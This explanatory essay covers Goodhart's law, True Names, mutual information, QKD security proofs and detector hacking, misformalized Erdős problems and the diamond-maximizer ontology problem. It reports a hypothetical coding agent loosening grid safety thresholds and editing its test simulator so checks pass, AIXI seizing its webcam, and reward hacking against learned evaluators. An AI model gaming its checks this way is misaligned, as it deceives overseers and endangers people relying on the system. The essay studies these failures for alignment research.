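# Ontology Shift and Interpretation Gaps as Threats to Optimization-Robust Definitions

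## What is an optimization-robust definition, and what links it to the world?

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want from them. Some alignment researchers want mathematical answers to questions that sound philosophical, such as what a goal is or when a signal leaks information. They hope to find optimization-robust definitions, which are formal definitions that still pick out the intended thing when someone or something searches hard for ways to satisfy the wording but not the intent. John Wentworth, who argues for this work in his 2022 essay *Why Agent Foundations?*, calls such a definition a "True Name".

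One objection to the programme is that a correct definition can still be linked to the world incorrectly. The link is a map from the symbols in a formula to the physical quantities, or the variables inside a learned model, that they stand for. A strong search will tend to find the places where this map is wrong. How serious this is depends on what makes a definition robust.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law holds that a measure that tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it once someone optimizes for the measure. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. Wentworth illustrates the law with a story about a Soviet nail factory. Planners rewarded the factory for the number of nails it made, and within a few years it was making huge numbers of tiny nails, closer to thumbtacks. The planners switched to total weight and got nails like lumps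 of steel. Either measure would have been a fair guide to the factory's output if nobody had rewarded the factory for it.

Stuart Armstrong's *All I know is Goodhart* separates a weak and a strong sense of Goodhart's law. In the weak sense, the proxy merely differs from the true goal. In the strong sense, maximizing the proxy leaves the true goal worse off than some default course of action would have. For example, if the true goal is nails and the proxy is "straight pieces of metal", a powerful agent that maximizes the proxy takes control of more and more of the world's metal, and the number of real nails collapses. Armstrong points out that the difference between the proxy and the goal cannot explain this collapse by itself. An odd utility function, twice the pieces of metal minus the real nails, differs from the proxy by the same amount in the opposite direction, and its value rises sharply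 when the agent maximizes the proxy.

One reason to expect the strong sense to hold for people's actual goals comes from a model that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell introduced in 2020, which the philosopher Sven Neth uses in *Against Proxy Optimization*. The state of the world is a list of features, resources are finite, and the proxy counts only some of the features. Maximizing the proxy then drives every feature it leaves out to its lowest possible value, because any resources spent on those features could go to the ones it counts. Neth's small example has two features, happiness x and beauty y, with true utility x + y and the constraint 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. Maximizing happiness alone ends near x = 4.25, y = 0. That is worse for someone who began at (3, 3), with a utility of 6, but slightly better for someone who began at (2, 2), with a utility of 4. Whether maximizing the proxy does damage therefore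 depends on the starting point. Neth's condition for damage is that the starting point contains a feature the proxy ignores, and that this feature is important enough that every state with it at its minimum is worse than the starting point.

The outcome also depends on how far the search goes. Optimization pressure is the strength of a search for states that score highly on some measure, whether the searcher is an adversary, a training process or an agent. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) represents this strength with a number, λ. The agent in the paper chooses its behaviour to maximize λ times the expected proxy reward, minus a penalty for straying from a default. With a small λ the agent stays close to the default, and with a large λ the proxy reward mostly determines what it does. The paper proves that, under a mild condition, optimizing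 some proxy that carries very little information about the true reward still does better than the default, provided λ is suitably limited. Alignment researchers who look for True Names want definitions that need no such limit.

### Correlation and mutual information

Wentworth disagrees with the conclusion many people draw from this, that every measure is an imperfect proxy and nobody can escape Goodhart's law. He gives an example from secure electronics. Engineers build a device that gives off some radio noise, and they worry that an adversary could use the noise to learn the device's internal signals. They design the device so that the noise has zero correlation with those signals. An adversary later extracts the signals using fourth-order statistics, which average products of four signal values, while correlation uses products of two. If the engineers had achieved zero mutual information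 between the noise and the signals, no analysis of the noise could have revealed anything about the signals.

The correlation of two random quantities X and Y is their covariance, E[XY] − E[X]E[Y] (where E means the average), divided by the square root of the product of their variances. The course notes *uncorrelated vs independent* (2012) contrast this with independence, which requires p(x, y) = p(x)p(y) for every pair of values x and y. Independence therefore fixes the whole joint distribution, whereas zero correlation fixes only the average E[XY].

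Mutual information is built on entropy. The entropy of X is H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x)), which, as Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, derives, is a lower limit on the average number of bits needed to report the value of X. The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the average entropy that remains in X for someone who knows Y. Mutual information is the difference:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

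Covariance can be zero even when mutual information is high. Let the secret X be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the device leak Y = X². Both X and XY, which equals X³, have an average of 0, so the covariance is 0 and the device passes the correlation test. But an eavesdropper who sees Y = 0 knows the secret exactly, and one who sees Y = 1 has to guess only its sign. The secret's entropy H(X) is log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits. One bit of uncertainty remains with probability 2/3, so H(X|Y) is about 0.667 bits. The mutual information is therefore about 0.918 bits, or 58% of the secret's entropy.

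Mutual information cannot miss a dependence in this way. As *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017) states, it is never negative, and it is zero only when the two quantities are independent. What makes it robust to an adversary is a further theorem, the data processing inequality. Let Z be anything the adversary computes from the leak Y, by whatever method, so that Z depends on the secret X only through Y. Then I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y). Bédard's proof writes the information that Y and Z jointly carry about X in two ways:

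I(X; Z) + I(X; Y|Z) = I(X; Y) + I(X; Z|Y)

The last term is zero because Z adds no information about X once Y is known. The second term is at least zero, so the inequality follows. If I(X; Y) is zero, then I(X; Z) is zero for every possible Z, including fourth-order statistics and methods not yet invented. Zero mutual information therefore rules out every attack that works from Y, not just the one kind ruled out by the zero correlation the engineers settled for.

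The example depends on the premise that the adversary's knowledge comes through Y. Commenters on Wentworth's essay questioned roughly this premise, and also whether any real device can reach exactly zero. The example is still mathematically valid, and it shows that at least one everyday notion, "no leak", has a definition that holds under unlimited optimization pressure.

Wentworth concedes that formal definitions are not the only route to robustness. Competitive markets and reputation solved the problem of bad nails long before economists had a theory of either, and one-time pads were obviously secure before anyone could prove it. But Wentworth argues that people also repeatedly got markets and encryption badly wrong, and that without a definition they could not tell which parts of a working scheme made it work. For alignment, Wentworth wants True Names for human values, or for something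 that points to them. Wentworth also wants True Names for "goal" and "optimizer", so that researchers could inspect a trained system for goals that nobody intended. Testing a candidate definition means showing, by proof and by experiment, that systems which satisfy it also have the other properties people expect of the concept.

### What an actual apple is

For most of these concepts, such as "wanting", it is much less clear what the symbols refer to than it is for "no leak". The engineers in the radio example already know which signal is the secret and which is the noise.

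A world model is the internal model an agent uses to predict its observations. Some of its variables stand for things the agent observes directly, such as the reading on a thermometer. Others are latent variables, which the agent has to infer, such as the temperature of the room or the proposition "there is a tree". The ontology of a world model is the set of things and variables it uses to describe the world. Physics and a cookbook can describe the same kitchen using different ontologies. An abstraction is a low-dimensional summary of one part of the world that keeps what is useful for predicting other parts. For example, temperature summarizes the motion of an enormous number of molecules in one number, which is most of what anyone needs to predict whether butter will melt. Wentworth lists both world models and abstraction among the concepts that need True Names, and the search for these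 later produced a proposal called the natural latent.

A reader of the essay asked why someone looking for a definition of human values should end up studying world models. Wentworth answered with an imaginary conversation between a philosopher and an alignment researcher. The philosopher begins a thought experiment in which Alice and Bob both want an apple, and the researcher, who is trying to write the example as a program, asks what "want" means mathematically. The philosopher proposes a utility function whose inputs are random variables in Alice's and Bob's world models. The researcher then gets stuck on what an "actual apple" is. The rules of probability specify how to update those variables on evidence, but they don't make any variable correspond to an apple. Without such a correspondence, Alice would want only a certain pattern of activity in her own sense data.

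Another reader found this pedantic, because the philosopher's puzzle only needed something that both people value. The program could treat the apple as an object with a single property, its owner, and give Alice one unit of utility whenever the owner is "alice". That is enough for the puzzle because the programmer has decreed that the record is the apple. But if a machine with the same utility function acts in a real orchard, somebody must link the record to the fruit. If the machine can get "alice" written into the record more easily than it can get an apple to Alice, the utility function gives it no reason to get her the apple.

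The same difficulty came up in the comments on Armstrong's post. One commenter imagined a reward of one point for every cone cell (a colour receptor in the human eye) that detects red, and an agent built to make sure that people can see red forever. The reward is easy to write down, but the builders must also "point to people", which takes a long description. If they get it wrong, an agent that maximizes hard may end up showing red to itself. A second commenter argued that a quantity such as one person's sense of beauty can be known only by measuring it in some way, so nobody can directly check even the size of a proxy's error.

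### The formula

The objection fits into one expression. Let D be the definition, and let L be the link, which takes the state of the world and returns values for the symbols in D. An agent that optimizes for the defined quantity does not optimize D by itself. It optimizes

D(L(world))

The agent can raise this number by making the thing D describes come about, or by bringing about a state in which L returns wrong but high-scoring values. A search that uses only the score can't distinguish the two, so it will settle on whichever scores higher. A proof that D is correct assumes that the symbols in D have been given the right values, so it offers no protection in states where L supplies the wrong ones.

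Marklund and colleagues describe a hypothetical case of this kind, although they present it as an ordinary flawed reward. A utility company has a highly capable coding agent maintain an energy grid's software, and rewards it for few outages and for passing periodic tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then modifies the simulator so that the tests still pass. Modifying the simulator would have worked just as well if the company had used a flawless definition of "the grid is at low risk" and taken its inputs from that simulator. The definition would still be flawless, but its symbols would refer to a grid that exists only in the edited simulator.

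### How large an error the link can have

It would be a poor objection if it showed only that links are imprecise, since every measurement is. Wentworth gave a test for when imprecision matters in the discussion under the essay, in reply to the complaint about exact zeros. Let u be the true utility and v the proxy, and suppose that v is within e of u in every state. Let a be the state with the highest true utility and b the state with the highest proxy score, which is the one the agent brings about. Then

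u(b) ≥ v(b) − e ≥ v(a) − e ≥ u(a) − 2e

The first step uses the error bound at b, the second holds because b maximizes v, and the third uses the error bound at a. Maximizing the proxy therefore loses at most 2e of utility, however powerful the agent is. The contrapositive gives the test. If maximizing a proxy loses a large amount of utility, the proxy is wrong somewhere by at least half that amount. Wentworth describes Goodhart failures as failures of generalization, not approximation.

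Neth's example is consistent with this. The best reachable state has a true utility of about 6.64, while maximizing happiness alone yields 4.25, a loss of about 2.4. The proxy must therefore be off by at least half that, or 1.2, somewhere. It is off where beauty is plentiful, because it ignores beauty, and no constant correction can bring its largest error below about 2.1.

The word "every" makes the test demanding. A small average error over familiar states gives no protection, because optimization moves beyond them. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes what usually happens when developers train a language model against a learned evaluator. Early on, high scores go with real quality. Stronger optimization then pushes the model towards kinds of output that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where superficial features dominate the score.

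The bound is sufficient but not necessary, so a proxy that fails Wentworth's test may still turn out well, but only if its errors happen to be of a harmless kind. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) examines heavy-tailed errors, whose extreme values are far more common than an exponential falloff would allow. When the sum of two independent heavy-tailed quantities is very large, one extreme draw is usually responsible, so a search for huge proxy scores can find huge errors instead of huge utility. In other cases, true utility grows without limit even though the proxy is somewhat misspecified.

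The link must pass the same test. Write L* for the link the designers meant and L for the one they built. The true utility is then D(L*(world)), the proxy is D(L(world)), and e is the largest gap between the two over all the states the agent can reach. Suppose D changes by at most K per unit change in its inputs, and L never differs from L* by more than d. Then e is at most Kd and the loss is at most 2Kd. An ordinary noisy sensor therefore does little harm unless K is very large. But a link that is accurate in every state anyone has examined still fails the test if it is badly wrong in a reachable state that nobody has examined. Defining L* also assumes that the designers' meaning settles what the symbols refer to, even in states they never imagined.

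Getting such a link right may take a great deal of information. Marklund and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much information a proxy must carry about the true reward for a very capable agent to maximize the proxy safely. The bound is roughly the number of bits that identify one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of safe outcomes the agent would have to try before finding one it can reach. For the coding agent, they suggest terabytes for the first factor and perhaps millions or billions for the second. The theorem assumes that the reward of one outcome reveals nothing about the reward of another, and an extension relaxes this only by letting outcomes within fixed groups share a reward. People who look for True Names assume the opposite, because a short formula can hold everywhere only if cases resemble one another. Mutual information is such a formula for "no leak". Developers who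 specify a link with labelled examples have no such formula, so the link's accuracy beyond those examples depends on how the learning system generalizes.

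## Can a correct definition fail through its implementation?

Zero mutual information is a sound definition of "no leak", but someone still has to build a device that satisfies it. Commenters on *Why Agent Foundations?* disagreed about whether anyone can. Their dispute was about the implementation gap, the difference between the system a proof describes and the system somebody built.

### Confirming a zero

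A commenter called TLW objected that engineers can never confirm zero mutual information in a physical device, because they only have a finite sample of its behaviour. In TLW's example, someone flips two fair coins three times each, and both happen to land heads, heads, tails. The coins are independent, so their true mutual information is zero, but computing it from the observed frequencies gives about 0.918 bits. TLW compared Wentworth's argument to solving the halting problem (deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop) by assuming a machine that solves it.

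A defender of the example replied that engineers don't need a general method. No program can decide whether every other program halts, yet programmers routinely write software without infinite loops. Engineers, the defender argued, can likewise design two components that share almost no information. TLW answered that programmers can read their code, but engineers see a physical device only from the outside. Any finite record of its inputs and outputs fits many different machines, including some that will behave differently later.

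TLW seems too pessimistic about coins but right about devices. After n independent flips, the usual estimate of mutual information overshoots a true zero by about 0.72/n bits on average, so a million flips can show with high confidence that any dependence is tiny. A device, however, might emit pure noise unless it receives one particular 64-bit word, and then emit its 256-bit key. A billion tests with random words have about one chance in 18 billion of hitting the trigger. Even a perfect calculation would not reveal the problem, because mutual information is an average, and with random inputs the average leak is about 10⁻¹⁷ bits. But an adversary who knows the word and can send it gets the whole key. The formula takes a probability distribution as an input, and engineers who supply the distribution of ordinary use leave the adversary out of the calculation.

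Another reply was that "zero" in engineering always means zero within some tolerance, and that a thick enough lead wall will achieve it. Engineers also know a good deal about how their hardware works, so it is not really a black box to them. The data processing inequality partly supports the point about tolerance, because if the radio noise carries at most ε bits about the key, no analysis of the noise can extract more. But the commenter who proposed the wall excluded cases with an intelligent and resourceful adversary, and the example was about such a case.

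One participant thought this mattered less for alignment, where the plan is to build systems that are on people's side and so would not search for every small flaw. TLW replied that the objection was mostly to the example, which is about containing something hostile. The participant accepted this and admitted that Wentworth had not really argued that True Names would make alignment achievable.

### Two harmless signals that give away a key

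A different commenter called the radio example "flat out wrong". The commenter said that the leaked radio signal, the device's electricity use and the private key might be pairwise independent, but an adversary who observes both the signal and the electricity use could still work out the key.

One-bit variables are enough to show this. Let the key K and the electricity reading E be independent fair coin flips, and let the radio signal be R = K ⊕ E. The symbol ⊕ means exclusive-or, which gives 0 when the two bits are equal and 1 when they differ. Four cases are equally likely:

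| K | E | R |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the two cases where R is 0, K is 0 in one and 1 in the other, and the same holds where R is 1. So R alone provides no information about K, and I(K; R) = 0. Likewise, I(K; E) = 0. But R ⊕ E always equals K, so together they determine the key, and I(K; R, E) = 1 bit. This is a one-time pad in which the radio signal is the encrypted message and the electricity meter reveals the pad.

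The definition is still correct. If the adversary can read both the antenna and the meter, the leak Y is the pair (R, E), and mutual information correctly measures the leak as one bit. Engineers who set Y = R are using the right definition but have linked Y to the wrong observations. If they instead check each channel separately and declare the device safe because each result is zero, they are using a worse definition, which misses some dependences, as a test for zero correlation does.

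For ordinary signals, the damage from an overlooked channel is at least limited:

I(K; R, E) = I(K; R) + I(K; E|R) ≤ I(K; R) + H(E)

An adversary who later learns ten extra bits therefore gains at most ten bits of information about the key.

### Unknown channels and unknown attacks

A third commenter argued that a True Name protects against unforeseen uses of known channels but not against unknown channels. Designers of a secure device may know about a channel but fail to foresee how an adversary could use it, as the engineers in the radio example failed to foresee fourth-order statistics. They may also miss a channel entirely because they failed to model an interaction, such as the vibrations the device makes while operating or a magnetic coupling between two parts they treat as independent. A True Name can still help engineers look for such channels. For example, if they make an adder circuit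 faster for some inputs than for others, the definition gives them a reason to check whether another part of the system could infer those inputs from the timing.

The commenter conceded that this leaves an implementation gap which a human adversary could exploit, and that if True Names are meant to make a plan safe against unlimited optimization, the strategy is "kind of sunk". The remaining defence was that people have to argue somehow that a system will be safe, and such an argument can't hold up without precise concepts. Another participant agreed, and added that a proof with explicit assumptions rules out large classes of unforeseen problems at once. If a proved property fails in practice, at least one assumption must be false, and people can find it.

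That last benefit depends on somebody noticing the failure.

### Quantum key distribution

In quantum key distribution (QKD), two people, Alice and Bob, create a shared secret key by exchanging quantum states, usually single photons. In the oldest protocol, BB84, Alice encodes each bit in one of two ways, and Bob measures each photon in one of two ways, both choosing at random. An eavesdropper, Eve, who measures a photon without knowing Alice's choice will sometimes disturb it. Alice and Bob compare some of their results, use the error rate to bound how much Eve can know about the key, and shorten it until she knows almost nothing about it. QKD is a good test of the dispute because its security proofs hold however much computing power Eve has.

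Researchers first had to correct the definition of secrecy itself, which used to call a key secure if Eve's *accessible information* was very small. This is the mutual information between the key and the result of the best measurement Eve can make on her quantum system. *Assumptions in Quantum Cryptography* (2015) explains that this definition assumes Eve's measurement does not depend on anything she learns later, when Alice and Bob use the key. But Eve can store her quantum system until part of the key becomes public and then choose her measurement. *Locking of accessible information and implications for the security of quantum cryptography* shows that one additional bit can then raise her accessible information by more than one bit, which the inequality above rules out for ordinary signals. The key may therefore be unsafe for some uses even if her accessible information starts out arbitrarily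 small.

If Eve's accessible information is exactly zero, every measurement gives the same statistics whatever the key is, so her system is independent of the key and nothing she learns later can help. The definition can fail only when the value is close to zero but not exactly zero. According to *Security in Quantum Cryptography* (2021), a bound below 2⁻ⁿ would prevent this failure for an n-bit key, and accessible information is also an adequate criterion if Eve has no quantum memory. Without such conditions, even a very small bound on accessible information guarantees little security.

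The criterion that replaced it is

½ ‖ρ_KE − τ_K ⊗ ρ_E‖₁ ≤ ε

Here ρ_KE is the joint state of the key and everything Eve holds, and τ_K ⊗ ρ_E is the ideal state, in which the key is uniformly random and independent of Eve. The left side is the trace distance between them. If it is at most ε, no test of the key and Eve's system together can distinguish the real state from the ideal one with an advantage greater than ε. The criterion is also composable, so Alice and Bob can use the key in another secure scheme and bound the total error by adding the two errors. The flaw in this case was in the definition, and better mathematics fixed it.

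*Hacking commercial quantum cryptography systems by tailored bright illumination* (Lydersen, Wiechers et al., 2010) examined two commercial quantum key distribution (QKD) systems. Their security proofs assumed detectors that respond to single photons in a certain way, but the real detectors behaved differently under bright light. Experiments showed that an eavesdropper, Eve, could use this difference to control what the detectors registered. She could then obtain the full key without being exposed by Alice and Bob's checks. The proofs were still correct, but they did not apply to these detectors. In the notation D(L(world)), L recorded "Bob has detected a photon from Alice" in situations where Eve had decided the result.

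Alice and Bob would not have discovered the false assumption by using the system, because everything they monitored looked normal. Researchers found it by deliberately attacking the hardware. Lydersen and colleagues informed both manufacturers before publishing. One introduced countermeasures, and the other said it had discontinued the model. The team warned that adding a meter to watch for bright light, an obvious remedy, would require including the meter in the security proof. Their general advice was to eliminate the large loopholes and account for the remaining imperfections in the proofs.

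### Replacing trust in the device with a test

*Towards Device-Independent Quantum Key Distribution with Photonic Devices* (Lanore, Valcarce and colleagues, 2026) describes a more radical approach, device-independent QKD, as a response to mismatches between the physical model and the implementation. Alice and Bob treat their devices as black boxes that Eve might have built, and judge them only by their inputs and outputs.

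In each test round, Alice gives her device a random setting x, which is 0 or 1, and Bob gives his a random setting y. Each device answers +1 or −1. Let E(x, y) be the average product of the two answers for a given pair of settings. Alice and Bob then compute the CHSH value, named after the physicists Clauser, Horne, Shimony and Holt:

S = E(0,0) + E(0,1) + E(1,0) − E(1,1)

Suppose the devices merely read their answers from a list that Eve wrote in advance. For each round the list contains Alice's possible answers a₀ and a₁ and Bob's possible answers b₀ and b₁, so the round contributes

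a₀(b₀ + b₁) + a₁(b₀ − b₁)

One bracket is always 0 and the other is 2 or −2, so the contribution is 2 or −2, and S cannot exceed 2 on average. Devices that share entangled particles can reach 2√2, or about 2.83. If S is reliably above 2, no such list existed, and Eve cannot have a complete copy of the answers.

A higher S leaves Eve with less. Stefano Pironio and colleagues proved in 2009, for attacks that treat every round alike, that Eve's information about each key bit is at most

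h((1 + √(S²/4 − 1)) / 2)

where h(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. At S = 2 the bound is one bit, so Eve may know everything. At S = 2√2 it is zero.

Detectors that give answers dictated by Eve would fail this test, provided that Alice and Bob count the rounds in which a detector gives no answer. If they discard those rounds, a rigged detector can fake a high S by giving no answer whenever the setting doesn't suit its list. *Towards Global Quantum Key Distribution* (2025) names this detection loophole as a key challenge. Treating the devices as black boxes also makes the protocol less tolerant of noise. For that reason, Lanore and colleagues could still write in January 2026 that only one experiment had produced a secret key. It used 3.5 metres of fibre.

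Two groups went much further the next month. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A building block of quantum repeaters for scalable quantum networks*, entangled two trapped ions through 10 km of fibre. Over about two months they collected 405,145 rounds, with S = 2.576 and an error rate of 3.6%. By the bound, Eve can learn at most 0.45 bits per round, and error correction uses up another 0.22, so about 0.33 bits per round would remain in an infinitely long run. The group's own figure is 0.325. But a finite run needs a large margin for statistical uncertainty, and they obtained 1,917 secret bits in total, enough to encrypt about 240 characters with a one-time pad.

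Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Device-independent quantum key distribution over 100 km with single atoms*, collected 1.2 million entangled pairs over 11 km in 624 hours. They estimate that these would yield about 135,000 secret bits at a permitted error of ε = 10⁻⁵, and that the yield would still be positive at 10⁻¹⁵. This is the kind of engineering tolerance the commenters had in mind, expressed in a sound unit. Both groups also report positive key rates at about 100 km, though only in the limit of unlimited data.

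In the newest experiment, from September 2026, Meiers, Haen and colleagues used an ion at only one end and measured the photon directly at the other (*An asymmetric atom-photon architecture for device-independent quantum key distribution over 25 km*). They found S = 2.75, with an uncertainty of about 0.15, above the 2.362 that their security model requires. They do not claim to have made a key, because they used the same data to choose the best time window and to compute the result. They also left out the 62% of trials in which they could not read a usable outcome from the ion. These failures did not measurably depend on the settings, but the group says this does not close the detection loophole.

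Every version still relies on several assumptions. *Quantum Key Distribution* (2025) lists secure laboratories, free and random choices of settings, and no unwanted leakage. Quantum theory must also be correct. Liu and colleagues have to trust the memories in which they record their inputs and results. Bluhm, Kossmann and Schwonnek (2026), in *Device independent quantum key distribution with robust self-tests*, describe device independence as replacing device models with "fundamental assumptions about the validity of quantum experiments". As a compromise, they propose that Alice and Bob each test their own equipment locally and then use a conventional security proof.

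Ensuring "no unwanted leakage" is the problem Wentworth's engineers started with. A device with a hidden radio transmitter can pass the CHSH test with a perfect score and then broadcast its answers to Eve. The test can't detect this, because the answers are the same whether or not a copy leaves the room, so the experimenters still rely on shielding. Lu and colleagues limit the laser that converts photons for the fibre to 200 nanoseconds per attempt, and their filters let through less than one ten-millionth of the stray light. Meiers and colleagues assume that nobody can reach the ion with light through the fibre, and they give physical reasons for this but derive no numerical bound.

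Device independence therefore makes the link much smaller but doesn't remove it. Alice and Bob no longer need an accurate model of every detector, but they still need to know that their rooms are sealed and their choices are random. These few conditions are easier to inspect than the inside of a detector, though TLW's objection still applies to each of them.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

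The gap can also appear where there is no hardware to model. Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and proofs so that a computer can check every step. In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) argues for checking software this way. He says it doesn't matter if a language model invents nonsense, because the checker will reject any invalid proof. For a mathematical theorem, the definition D is "this formula has a valid proof", and the link is the translation of the question people care about into the formula.

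In November 2025 Aristotle, Harmonic's automated prover, found a Lean proof for problem 124 in an online collection of Paul Erdős's problems. When Nguyễn (2025), in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, asked on the Lean community's forum whether this was a big deal, Kevin Buzzard replied that somebody first had to confirm that the formal statement was correct. Erdős had stated the problem in three papers but left out a key hypothesis in two of them. Without that hypothesis, the problem follows from Brown's criterion, a known test for whether every whole number is a sum of distinct terms of a given sequence. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Terence Tao as saying that nobody had noticed this until Boris Alexeev of Harmonic applied Aristotle, which solved the weaker version within hours.

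The proof was valid, so the error was not in D. Alexeev believed that the Lean statement faithfully expressed a slightly stronger form of the conjecture on the website. If so, the error arose before the conjecture was stated in Lean, because what Erdős wrote differed from what he meant.

*Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes an open library of unsolved problems in Lean, classifies such mistakes. A misformalization is a formal statement that does not capture the intended one. In a *translation* error, the original text is accurate and explicit, but the formula departs from it. An *underspecified* text is accurate but lacks detail. In a *source* error, the text does not say what its author intended, as with problem 124. Source errors are the hardest for a Lean expert without specialist knowledge to fix, presumably because the formula and the text agree.

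Erdős's problem 978 shows how a small omission can make a problem trivial when it is read literally. It asks, for a polynomial f of degree k, whether infinitely many values f(n) are "(k−2)-power-free", meaning that no prime raised to the power k−2 divides them. For k = 3 this would mean that no prime divides f(n), so f(n) would have to be 1 or −1. A cubic polynomial takes those values only finitely often, so the literal answer is trivially no. Repeated attempts to formalize the problem led its editors to add several conditions, including k > 3. A mathematician reading the original would have assumed such conditions without thinking, but a prover searches for any proof of the formula it receives, so it will tend to find the readings that make the problem easy.

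The same kind of search helps when the statement is right and fixed, because all it can do then is find a valid argument for that statement. In *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026), ChatGPT's draft proof relied on a map that was supposed to send different inputs to different outputs, but did not. Aristotle formalized the result anyway. The human authors noticed the error only afterwards, and when they translated the Lean proof back into ordinary mathematics, they found that Aristotle had replaced the faulty map with one that worked.

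Mathematicians have responded by writing or checking the formal statements themselves. Feedbagel's *AI-Assisted Mathematical Problem Solving* quotes Tao's account of work on problem 367, in which Alexeev used Aristotle to formalize the proof but wrote the final statement by hand "to guard against AI exploits". For the benchmark *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), an author reviewed every automatically written statement for faithfulness to the original problem. This approach can work, as it did for Erdős Problem #728, where people had replaced an older formal statement with one closer to the intended question. Sothanaphan (2026), in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, writes up the Lean proof, which experts regard as the first full resolution of an Erdős problem by an AI system on its own.

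A proof checker will accept a valid argument for a misread problem. *LeanMarathon* (2026) reports that in a Google DeepMind sweep of Erdős problems, only 6.5% of 200 candidate solutions were "meaningfully correct". It suggests that a complete Lean proof closes this gap, but such a proof closes only the part that comes from faulty arguments.

A proof checker is a program, so it can have bugs. Kleppmann considers it virtually impossible to get an invalid proof past one, since it is a small amount of code that people have also verified. But in September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits published a bug that affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean accepting a proof of the theorem short enough to fit in a screenshot, when a genuine formalization had taken 13 million lines. The next version fixed the bug.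 This was an implementation gap in the strict sense, because the logic was sound but the program did not match it.

### What proofs about software leave out

Kleppmann argues that if AI makes proofs about software much cheaper, people can verify far more of it, and would then trust machine-written code that comes with a proof over code written by hand. How much such a proof guarantees depends on what it states. For example, a proof might show only that single-threaded programs built from a particular library cannot crash with a memory error on inputs up to a set size.

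A reader can tell from that statement that the library has not been proved secure in every respect. The statement excludes larger inputs, multithreaded programs, and every fault other than a memory error. The proof, like any proof about software, also assumes that the processor carries out its instructions as specified. The formal statement of problem 124 gave no such warning, and for years neither did the English one. Kleppmann expects that as proving becomes automatic, the hard part will be writing the specification, which requires deciding whether the proved properties are the ones that matter. The absence of memory errors is comparatively easy to specify because programmers already agree on what a memory error is.

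## What happens to a goal when the world model it was written in is replaced?

Engineers who discover that their detectors malfunction under bright light can correct the link. An agent that keeps learning is harder to deal with because, even if its designers link a definition to its world model correctly at first, the agent may later replace the ontology that the link refers to. Alignment researchers use the term "ontology identification" for the problem of keeping a goal attached to the same things in the world as the agent's model changes.

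### The diamond maximizer

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015) set the standard test case in *Diamond maximizer*, a page on Arbital, an online encyclopedia that covers AI alignment. The task is to write a program that would turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond, given practically unlimited computing power. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. Any nucleus with six protons counts as carbon, however many neutrons it has.

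Filling the universe with diamond is a useful goal to study, though nobody particularly wants it, because it is so simple that designers can't blame a failure on the complexity of human values. In an easier version of the problem, the agent also has a computer outside the physical world and doesn't have to deal with other agents like itself. According to Arbital, the main remaining difficulty is probably ontology identification.

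Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* points out that the designers may not know what diamond ultimately consists of or how the agent's world model represents it. The second problem already arises for AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every program capable of predicting its sensory inputs. One of those programs may contain a simulation of every atom on Earth, but no general rule finds the diamonds inside an arbitrary program. AIXI can therefore maximize only functions of its own inputs. If its designers reward it for seeing diamonds, it will take control of its webcam and show itself pictures of them. Researchers who train a second network to report whether a diamond is still in its vault face a version of the same problem.

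### What the agent does when it learns about protons

Arbital isolates the other difficulty by imagining a world model that the programmers can read completely. They live around 1900 and know about atoms but not about nuclei. They build AIXI-atomic, an agent whose hypotheses are all universes of classical atoms. Each atom has a type number (6 for carbon) and a list of the atoms bonded to it. The utility function counts the type-6 atoms whose lists contain exactly four other type-6 atoms. This count is exact in any universe the agent can consider.

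The agent then sees experimental results that reveal protons, neutrons and electrons. A person who wanted diamonds would conclude that a carbon atom is really a nucleus with six protons, surrounded by electrons, and would keep wanting diamonds. AIXI-atomic has no hypothesis in which protons are real, so it has to explain the experiments with classical atoms. The simplest explanation left is an enormous computer, itself built from classical atoms, that simulates nuclear and quantum physics and feeds the results to the agent's webcam. The only diamonds the agent can count are in the universe outside that computer, so it chooses its actions for their effects there. Arbital does not say what behaviour would result.

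Better physics would not help by itself. Suppose the designers add hypotheses with protons but leave the utility function alone. It finds no type-6 objects in the new universes and returns the same constant c for all of them. Let p be the probability that the agent still gives to universes of indivisible atoms. The expected utility of an action a is then

EU(a) = p · E[U | a, indivisible atoms] + (1 − p) · c

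If the agent can't change p, the last term is the same for every action, so the agent ranks its actions as if p were 1, even when p is one in a trillion. A powerful agent whose goal refers to nothing in the real world may therefore use everything it can reach for the sake of a universe that almost certainly doesn't exist, rather than sit idle.

The crisp definition doesn't prevent any of this, because it is precise only about type-6 objects. In the notation D(L(world)), D is the rule "count the carbon atoms with four carbon neighbours". That rule stays precise, but L no longer has any carbon atoms to supply to it. Programmers today could write the definition in terms of protons, as Yudkowsky does, but physicists have known about quantum fields for less than a century and may yet find something more fundamental. According to Arbital, the problem will probably also appear long before an agent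 discovers new physics, since an agent may change how it represents diamonds just to save computation.

### Proposed fixes

The common-sense step from "type 6" to "six protons" is an example of what Arbital calls utility rebinding. An agent that is unsure how to reinterpret its goal could ask its programmers, but only if it can still identify them, because "programmer" is also a term in the old ontology. If the agent's definition says that programmers consist of indivisible carbon atoms, the agent will find no programmers to ask.

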